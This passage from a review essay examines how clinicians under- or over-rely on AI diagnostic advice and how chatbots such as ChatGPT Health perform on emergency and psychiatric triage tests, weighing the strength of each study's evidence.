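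Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. He used 15 findings, many of them rare, so accuracy was already high without AI, at 90.09%. It rose to 90.61% with AI.

Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more from AI than others with a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Gains were also larger for those whose confidence better matched their accuracy, when compared with equally accurate colleagues. A one-standard-deviation difference in either trait was associated with a difference in improvement of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, about as large as the average improvement.

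Overconfidence in one's own reading has much the same effect as giving the AI too little weight. Suppose two radiologists are both right 90% of the time when they rule out a condition, but one is 90% confident and the other is 98% confident. The AI then provides independent evidence that favours the condition by 20 to 1. The first radiologist believes the odds are 9 to 1 against the condition, so the evidence is strong enough to change their answer. The second believes the odds are 49 to 1 against, so they don't change theirs.

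However, Martin's result is fragile. Neither association was statistically significant among the 140 radiologists he used to approximate Yu and colleagues' sample. The association with confidence also stopped being significant when he measured confidence in other ways. His findings are correlational, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI. A hospital that wants to know which radiologists benefit from AI would do better to test each one with and without the system.

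### When the team, the person or the AI is best

Kong and colleagues built both errors into a general model of a two-option decision. It has five parameters:

- The person's capability and the AI's capability determine how accurate each is alone.
- Overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.
- Correlation awareness (α) runs from 0, for someone who ignores the overlap, to 1, for someone who accounts for it correctly.
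- Trust (β) multiplies the weight that the person would otherwise give the AI's evidence. It is 1 for someone who doesn't discount the AI.

For a person who ignores the overlap entirely, the model has three regions: one where the team is the most accurate, one where the person alone is, and one where the AI alone is. The person can do worse with the AI than without it only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. This means that more than half of the AI's evidence must overlap if the person fully trusts the AI (β = 1), and more than 86% if β = 0.285.

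The following figures come from the model's formulas, for a person who is right 75% of the time alone and ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | Trust (β) | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Team is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | never | below 80% | above 80% |
| 50% | 0.285 | never | below 78% | above 78% |
| 90% | 1 | below 73% | 73% to 76% | above 76% |
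| 90% | 0.285 | below 64% | 64% to 75% | above 75% |

When a weak AI relies largely on the same information as the person, it adds little that is new, and the person can end up counting much of the shared information twice. Giving the AI's advice less weight limits this error, so the person alone is best over a smaller range when trust is low. But it also lets the AI alone overtake the team at a lower level of AI strength. Encouraging clinicians to trust an AI more could therefore make their decisions less accurate if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they already know.

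In this model, if there is any overlap and the human ignores it, the human's errors make the team perform worse than a sufficiently capable AI alone.

### Where the figure of a quarter comes from

Kong and colleagues estimated β at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). They define β relative to the weight a rational person would give the AI after allowing for the overlap. With no overlap, that weight is 1, so 0.285 is the exponent in the illustration about odds.

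This estimate comes from online workers, not clinicians, in the experiment where they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. It uses data from 315 of them, who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and stated their confidence before seeing the AI's response.

The radiologists' 0.26 and the online workers' figure measure different things, so the first doesn't independently confirm the second. The 0.26 is the weight the radiologists gave the AI's evidence if they ignored the overlap, while the online workers' figure is a fraction of the correct weight. Kong and colleagues note that someone could fit their model to the radiology data, but don't report doing so.

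The online workers also had less information about the AI than the radiologists, who saw CheXpert's probability for each condition. To measure the strength of the chatbots' evidence, the researchers had each chatbot answer the same question up to 50 times and calculated how often it was right. The workers saw only one response, so they couldn't know whether GPT-4o was right on that question 98% of the time or 60%, and some of their apparent distrust may have been reasonable caution.

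The workers' evidence also overlapped little with the AI's in that experiment. The researchers estimated that the workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, so double-counting could do little harm. They also rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely. A radiologist and an AI examining the same X-ray probably share much more evidence, so correlation neglect should matter more in radiology.

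More trust would have helped GPT-4o's users. When they initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the chatbot's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to the 88.4% GPT-4o achieved alone. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the chatbot's answer and judge its reasoning.

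### Cardiologists and severe aortic stenosis

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Cardiologists assess it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and rely heavily on the pressure difference across the valve, called the gradient. Severe narrowing is easy to miss in patients whose gradient is low, for example because their heart pumps weakly.

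In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI they had developed, EchoSolv AS, by having five cardiologists read 200 echocardiograms with and without it. An expert panel had judged that 100 of the patients had severe stenosis, 50 had moderate stenosis, and 50 had mild or none.

| Severe cases correctly identified | AI alone | Cardiologists alone | Cardiologists with AI |
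|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| 47 with a high gradient | 100% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| 53 with a low gradient | 100% | 66.4% | 71.7% |

The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists still missed 16.2% of them when using it, compared with 20.6% on their own. That reduction is only about a fifth of what they could have achieved by accepting its flags. It could be due to chance, as could the rise in the study's main measure, the AUROC, from 0.865 to 0.883. The AI did make the cardiologists 24% faster.

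The cardiologists may have thought that the AI added nothing, because it analyses only the measurements, which they already had, and not the images. But it looks for patterns across many measurements, including signs of strain elsewhere in the heart, while a cardiologist may concentrate on the gradient. It can therefore draw different evidence from the same data. A cardiologist who assumes that the AI adds nothing will ignore it in the low-gradient cases where it could help most.

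Playford and colleagues report that the most experienced cardiologists barely changed their reports, and suggest that long-standing habits are slow to change. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference was not statistically significant, and it depends largely on one cardiologist, board-certified for more than five years, who did not improve with the AI. The other four improved significantly as a group, but excluding the person who responded worst would make almost any group look better.

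The AI detected every case of severe stenosis, but it also falsely flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, all of whom had signs of heart damage. In this study, 100 of its 118 flags (85%) were right, because half of the patients had severe stenosis. If 5% of a clinic's patients had severe stenosis, 10% had moderate stenosis and the rest had mild stenosis or none, only about 58% of its flags would be right at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A cardiologist used to such a clinic would reasonably hesitate before accepting a flag, though an extra test may still be worthwhile for a patient with moderate stenosis and heart damage.

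### When discounting the AI is reasonable

An AI's stated probability may be wrong for the patients it is used on. If a system's evidence appears to favour disease by 9 to 1 but has been worth only 2 to 1 at a particular hospital, a clinician there would be right to give it about a third of its apparent weight (an exponent of about 0.32).

A clinician with no record of the AI's performance on local patients can't know whether such a discount is right, and a short record doesn't help much. If 9 of an AI's first 10 flags are correct, its true rate of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. If 90 of 100 are correct, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. Most clinicians won't see the outcomes of 100 flagged patients for a long time, but a hospital could collect these outcomes and share the results.

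Lack of information is a weaker excuse for the radiologists who used CheXpert. Before the experiment, they saw how it had performed against other radiologists and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. The patients came from Stanford, where the earlier comparison had taken place. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They seem to have believed it was good and still given it too little weight.

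Clinicians seem to change how much weight they give an AI as they gain experience with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

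Over the whole period, the radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative findings but only 84% of its positive ones. Good use of the AI would produce this pattern when most scans show no clot, though a bias against alarms could also produce it. A review that the researchers cite found that AI systems of this kind detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If 10% of patients have a clot, about 98% of such a system's negative findings will be right, but only 41% of its positive ones. This hospital's AI may well be more accurate, but a positive finding would still usually deserve more scrutiny than a negative one.

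Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the fall in rejections was an improvement. The radiologists may have learned that the AI's positive findings were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias and stopped checking. Some still rejected half of its positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some must have been giving the AI too much or too little weight. To find out which ones, the hospital would need to know which of the AI's findings were correct. Radiologists who had learned from experience would now accept more of its correct findings while still rejecting its false alarms, whereas those who had stopped checking would accept more of both.

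## Physicians whose AI adviser becomes unreliable

A physician who has good reason to trust an AI can look much like one who has stopped checking it, until the AI gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, gave 48 physicians a system that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

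Mark Neely (2026), who writes about AI governance, reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. Because the sample is so small, the share of physicians who would speak up unprompted could plausibly be between 5% and 25%. Even 25% would be low, given that the AI went from usually right to always wrong.

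The physicians were poor at detecting the malfunction, but they did limit the damage. At the start, they were about 9 percentage points less accurate than the AI. In the last set of cases, all of the AI's advice was wrong, but the physicians still got more than half of the cases right, which made them 58 points more accurate than the AI.

It is harder to know how much the wrong advice misled the physicians, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last set. The mismatch was another sign that something had gone wrong, but it may also have made the heart sounds harder to classify. The physicians got 42% of the cases wrong, and they might have gotten some of those wrong without any AI.

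### Why a failing AI is hard to notice

The fall in accuracy does not by itself show whether the physicians adapted. If they had followed right advice 84% of the time and corrected 58% of wrong advice throughout, their accuracy would have been 81%, 74%, 71% and 58% as the AI declined. The first and last of these figures match the reported results, even though this calculation assumes no change in behaviour. Physicians who had noticed the decline should have corrected a growing share of the errors. Their answers about whether the AI had worsened are therefore better evidence of what they noticed than their accuracy is.

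Clinicians who never learn the right answers have few ways to detect a decline in the AI's accuracy. One is to notice that they disagree with the AI more often. Suppose a physician is right on 75% of two-option cases and makes errors unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Share of cases on which the physician disagrees with it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 75% |

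If a physician's disagreements with the AI rise from three in ten cases to four or five, the cause could easily be a run of difficult patients. A rise to seven or eight should make any physician suspicious, provided they form their own view of each case. If the AI's answer sways them towards agreeing with it, the number of disagreements rises by less and the warning is weaker.

Neely points out that the failure in the experiment was far more abrupt than most failures in practice. That should have made it easier to spot, so physicians might do even worse with an AI that declines slowly. But clinicians in a hospital would have more time, and could consult colleagues and see what happened to some of their patients. The experiment also tested only one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Someone who is unsure how to classify a heart sound has little basis for deciding that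 the AI is wrong. The researchers call the result initial evidence.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

One group in the heart-sound study had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a case through when they might otherwise take a shortcut. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed forcing strategies for clinical decisions, and a later paper, *To trust or to think*, reported that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. (*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) cites both.)

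Forcing physicians to answer before seeing the AI's answer did not help them in this study. In the last set of cases, those who answered first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because only 48 physicians were divided between the two arrangements, the 13-point difference is weak evidence that forcing does harm.

The result is odd because all the advice in that set was wrong, so physicians lost nothing by ignoring it. Those who answered first must either have classified many of the sounds wrongly on their own or have abandoned correct answers. Forcing physicians to answer first can't give them a skill they lack, so the first explanation would be only weak evidence against the practice. The second would mean that committing to an answer gave them little protection. Comparing their initial and final answers would distinguish these explanations.

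Other experiments give only modest support to cognitive forcing, such as having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study deferred to the AI less when they answered first, but they were no more accurate. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The heart-sound result suggests that thinking first may not be enough.

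*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having physicians assess a case before or after seeing the AI's analysis, using 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who went first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. But GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence about which order is better when the AI is wrong.

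It did reveal a drawback of having the clinician go first. The physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot, and its analysis then seemed to anchor on them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in GPT-4's analysis 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less useful as a second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by having the physician record an answer that the AI doesn't see.

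### Physicians who saw how every patient fared

In most of these experiments, participants did not find out during the task whether the AI had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians the outcome after every patient. Their two experiments included 105 and 118 physicians.

Each physician imagined using a drug still in development to treat 60 patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then saw whether that patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

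The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were uninformative. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50, the difference between the two. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
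|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The labels changed how often the physicians treated patients and how effective they rated the drug, with effect sizes of 0.91 and 0.95 standard deviations for treatment and 0.70 and 0.69 for the ratings. If the individual differences roughly followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.7 would mean about three-quarters of the physicians rated the drug as more effective for the "high" group. The physicians' general attitudes towards AI, and how reliable they thought this AI was, did not significantly affect how often they treated patients in the first experiment.

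In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the AI's labels look right to anyone who only counted recoveries. The physicians treated more "high" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

The second experiment rules out that explanation, because 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or whether the physician treated them. The labels still shifted the ratings by 20 points. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people infer that a treatment causes recovery when the two often occur together. On average, the physicians saw about 16 "high" patients recover after treatment but only about 8 "low" patients, because they had treated more "high" patients. Physicians who treated more "low" patients also tended to rate the drug as more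 effective for those patients. This is consistent with the suggestion, but the correlation can't show whether treating more patients raised the ratings or the reverse.

The ratings for "high" patients were also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often patients got better after the drug without considering how often they got better without it. That would explain why physicians thought a useless drug worked, but not why they thought it worked better in one group.

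Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no information about the AI's accuracy, and usually work with classifications that someone has already tested. Sixty patients also provide little evidence. A typical physician in the first experiment treated 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 20 points or more about one time in six by chance, so a physician who started out believing the AI had no strong reason to stop.

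The physicians' ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. They averaged about 57 across the two groups, on a scale where 50 meant "moderately effective". Since 70% of untreated patients recovered, even a perfect drug could have raised the recovery rate by only 30 percentage points.

The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and participants reported their own profession. When asked again whether they worked as doctors, all of them said yes. Any impostors would have made the physicians' results look more like the general public's, which matters because the same team had found similar results with anonymous internet users in 2025. The task also left out almost everything a doctor would normally use to question a label, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a label can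 outweigh outcomes when a physician has no other information, but weaker evidence that it does so for familiar diseases.

### What might cause automation bias

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and these experiments can rule out only the simplest version of each.

Clinicians may check less because their attention is limited and the AI seems to have done the work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that traced automation bias to how people allocate attention. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users also defer more when advice is harder to verify. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had only ten seconds per image. The experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong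 advice equally often with and without the time limit (19 times in 280). When they did so under time pressure, however, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 when they had no time limit. Reduced checking could explain these larger errors, but so could stronger anchoring under time pressure. Counting how often physicians replay a heart sound or zoom in on an image would test more directly whether they check less.

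Another possible explanation is that physicians anchor on the AI's answer. *Do as AI say* suggests that a proposed diagnosis may lead them to look for features that fit it. If this were the main problem in the heart-sound study, forming a view before seeing the AI's answer should have helped. It didn't, which counts against this explanation, although a physician can record a first answer without thinking very hard.

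Users of an AI that is rarely wrong may also learn to stop looking for errors. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this kind of trust in their mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the purported AI was right on the first 10 of 50 mammograms and wrong on 12 of the next 40. All 27 radiologists saw the accurate run first, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed to their errors. In the heart-sound study, the AI's errors were common by the second set of cases, so their rarity can't explain why physicians still missed the decline later on, but a habit formed while the AI was 90% accurate might. Researchers could test this by starting some physicians with an unreliable AI and then improving it.

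Finally, clinicians often don't find out whether the AI was right. Vinas and colleagues' results show that seeing outcomes is not enough to solve this problem. But in their study, 30% of treated patients failed to recover regardless of their label, so no single patient's outcome could prove the AI wrong. A radiologist who learns that a biopsy found no cancer gets much clearer feedback and might learn faster.

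Some of what researchers call automation bias may have little to do with machines. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it supposedly came from an AI or from another person. Vinas and colleagues did not test physicians who got the same labels from a human colleague, so their experiments can't distinguish deference to AI from deference to any official-looking classification.

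### How physicians can reject good advice and accept bad advice

Under-reliance on the AI explained nearly all of the performance gap among the optometrists advised on glaucoma referrals, while the physicians in the heart-sound study often followed a faulty AI's advice. The same people can make both errors. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found both among 223 dermatologists recruited mainly through a German professional association in 2023.

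Each dermatologist judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, saw an AI's assessment, and could then revise their answers. The researchers set the AI to be right on 19 of the 24 and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate. Its advice raised their accuracy by only one percentage point, to 65%, leaving them about 14 points behind the AI.

The table compares them with the physicians who used Chanda and colleagues' dermatology system, which is based on Llama-4 Scout. Each percentage covers only cases where the advice could have changed the result.

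| | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 10% (139 of 1,384) | 14% (82 of 569) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 64% (110 of 171) | 35% (17 of 48) |

In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists accepted 10% of the AI advice that would have corrected them and 14% of the advice that would have misled them. The difference may come partly from the scoring. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. Someone who correctly rated a malignant lesion at 65 could therefore become wrong by moving five points towards the AI's advice, while someone who had rated it at 20 had to move more than 40 points to be counted as correct.

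Physicians can both reject good advice and accept bad advice, because the two errors happen in different cases. A physician who couldn't tell when the AI was right, and who switched to its answer in 40% of their disagreements, would reject 60% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake and accept 40% of the advice that would cause one. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did better, switching nearly twice as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong, but they still made both errors frequently.

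An error's reported rate also depends on what researchers divide by. Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias in about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. By that measure, Chanda and colleagues' rate would be about 2% instead of 35%. A low rate calculated this way may mean only that the AI was rarely wrong.

Physicians who know a subject well may tend to ignore advice, while those who know it less well may tend to accept it. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their diagnostic accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% correctly disagreed when the AI was wrong. GPs who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting its errors. The same doctor might dismiss the AI on a familiar rash and defer to it on an unusual one.

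People sometimes follow advice they doubt. Most participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* were nurses. The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have found the advice plausible or had no easy way to check it.

Changing how much clinicians trust an AI is therefore unlikely to fix both errors, rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept right advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer when the advice was wrong. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and were less likely to do either.

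## AI triage and referral systems tested on their own

The gap in accuracy between an AI alone and its users matters only if the AI would do as well with real patients as it did in the test. If an AI scores 80% on vignettes but would be right only 55% of the time in a clinic, a clinician who is right 60% of the time is more accurate. Researchers have tested several triage and referral systems without a user, and the scores vary a lot with the cases, the form of the answer and the equipment that supplies the data.

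### Which emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from 9 to 11 January and reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels of urgency, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of them. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a friend's or relative's reassurance or an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This gave 960 responses, and the table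 covers the 480 with a single correct answer.

| Correct answer | Responses | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. One involved a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times without full relief. The other involved a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists the misses for each version.

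| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 missed | 15 of 16 missed |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 missed | 0 of 16 missed |

In every miss, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It identified the asthma patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide. This is a warning sign because people who are wheezing usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide. But it then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

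The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. Including them in the main set would have lowered the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies the product misses in general, but it points to a weakness with emergencies that are still developing.

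In 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the gut, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time, so a stricter panel would have counted many more misses.

ChatGPT Health seems to have given less urgent advice when test results were reassuring, whether or not that was appropriate. It correctly advised a patient with a sore throat and a negative strep test to stay at home in all 16 variants, but without the test result, it told the patient to see a doctor in 13 of 16. In the ketoacidosis case, it sometimes named the condition correctly but then called it mild or pointed to normal potassium. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16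 with normal results. However, the banner appeared inconsistently in general, and for another suicidal patient it appeared more often when lab results were included.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions and add context. It was also available to only a limited number of people while the company worked on its safety and reliability. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI also said that it continually updates the model.

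The objection that the test allowed no conversation is fair. The researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that the test was generous, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as the Oxford participants did. But a test with a single message can't measure how much a chatbot's follow-up questions would help.

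OpenAI has also said that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). This defence is weaker because the test was about when to seek care. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that OpenAI's description of the product includes advising users on how urgently to follow up with a clinician.

### The same cases with a different answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. They used one variant of each vignette and changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both. An independent physician checked that the versions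 in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency.

| Format | Right, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 variants and missed one of the four emergencies. With the original prompt, the six models missed only the asthma patient without test results.

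When the models could answer a patient naturally, their answers often didn't fit the scale. This makes the table seem to contradict OpenAI, because the models appear to miss the most emergencies in this format. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no option for "today", and the two LLMs that scored the answers often recorded this advice as seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department all 12 times.

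Most of the models' free answers (60%) gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A doctor on the phone might give similar advice, then wait for the result. The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this kind of advice safe, but it relies on the patient to carry out the plan.

An earlier experiment in the same paper found the opposite effect. The researchers wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it answered by letter and 25 times when it answered in its own words. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0 and 25, while both Claude models recommended it every time in either format. The first version of the paper concluded that the format, not the model's capability, drives triage failure. After the larger test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim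 that natural conversation rescues performance.

The replication still supports the claim that the measured rate of missed emergencies depends heavily on the format, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health is safe. The Mount Sinai team's log listed ChatGPT Health's underlying model as GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than most of the models in the replication. The models also generated new answers for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

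Ramaswamy and colleagues can still claim that the January version of ChatGPT Health usually told this asthma patient to wait a day or two when it had to choose one option. Their finding about the crisis banner also stands, because the replication didn't test it. It is less certain that the asthma advice was wrong. The physician in the replication doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer, and the models didn't reliably choose it in any format when the case had no test results. Excluding the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 32 emergencies (16%), and the lab results it was given showed ketoacidosis in all five.

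### Different tasks, different errors

Chatbots made almost the opposite mistakes with psychiatric cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 112 vignettes to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in March 2026. The four triage levels ranged from routine care to immediate assessment. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but 97% of their errors were over-triage. They were right on only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, worse than guessing.

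Almost half (48%) of the patients who needed to be seen within 24–48 hours were told to seek help immediately. If a service had ten such patients for every true emergency, it would receive about five unnecessary immediate referrals for each necessary one.

The chatbots were better at ranking the cases than at deciding where each level should begin. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as treating its "24–48 hours" as "within a week". When they applied the corrections to reworded messages about the same patients, accuracy rose and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. A developer could therefore remove some of the over-triage without adding to the model's knowledge, although nobody has shown that the corrections work on new patients.

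Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, so differences between products may partly reflect a choice about which error to risk. But the missed psychiatric emergencies also resembled the missed asthma emergencies. The chatbots often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly, but recommended care within 24–48 hours because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other classic sign of an emergency.

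These figures probably overstate how well the chatbots would do in ordinary use. An LLM wrote the messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every relevant fact. The correct triage levels are also debatable, since two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. When Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians considered emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

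Products can also differ on identical cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test in which OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the Mount Sinai emergencies. It under-triaged 25% of those with symptoms alone and none of those with test results, whereas ChatGPT Health did slightly worse with test results than without them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. None of the three over-triaged more than 7.3% of cases overall, so a strong bias towards urgent care isn't inevitable.

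### When the right answer is a question

All of these tests supplied enough information to choose a level of care. In *CARE-Bench* (August 2026), each case is revealed in up to three stages, and at some of them the correct response is to ask for more information. The paper tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at 269 such stages. An LLM classified each response as asking for more information, suggesting self-care, recommending non-urgent care, or recommending urgent care.

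Only 19.0% of the models' responses included a question when one was needed. A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment straight away, which could end the conversation too early.

With the brief instruction, the models chose the right action 58% of the time across all stages and 74% at the final stage, when they had all the facts. Some of that improvement comes from the mix of cases, since asking for more information is rarely the right action at the end.

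Models also erred in different directions. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where it should have asked a question or suggested self-care. Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 14.6% of those cases, but failed to recommend any in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

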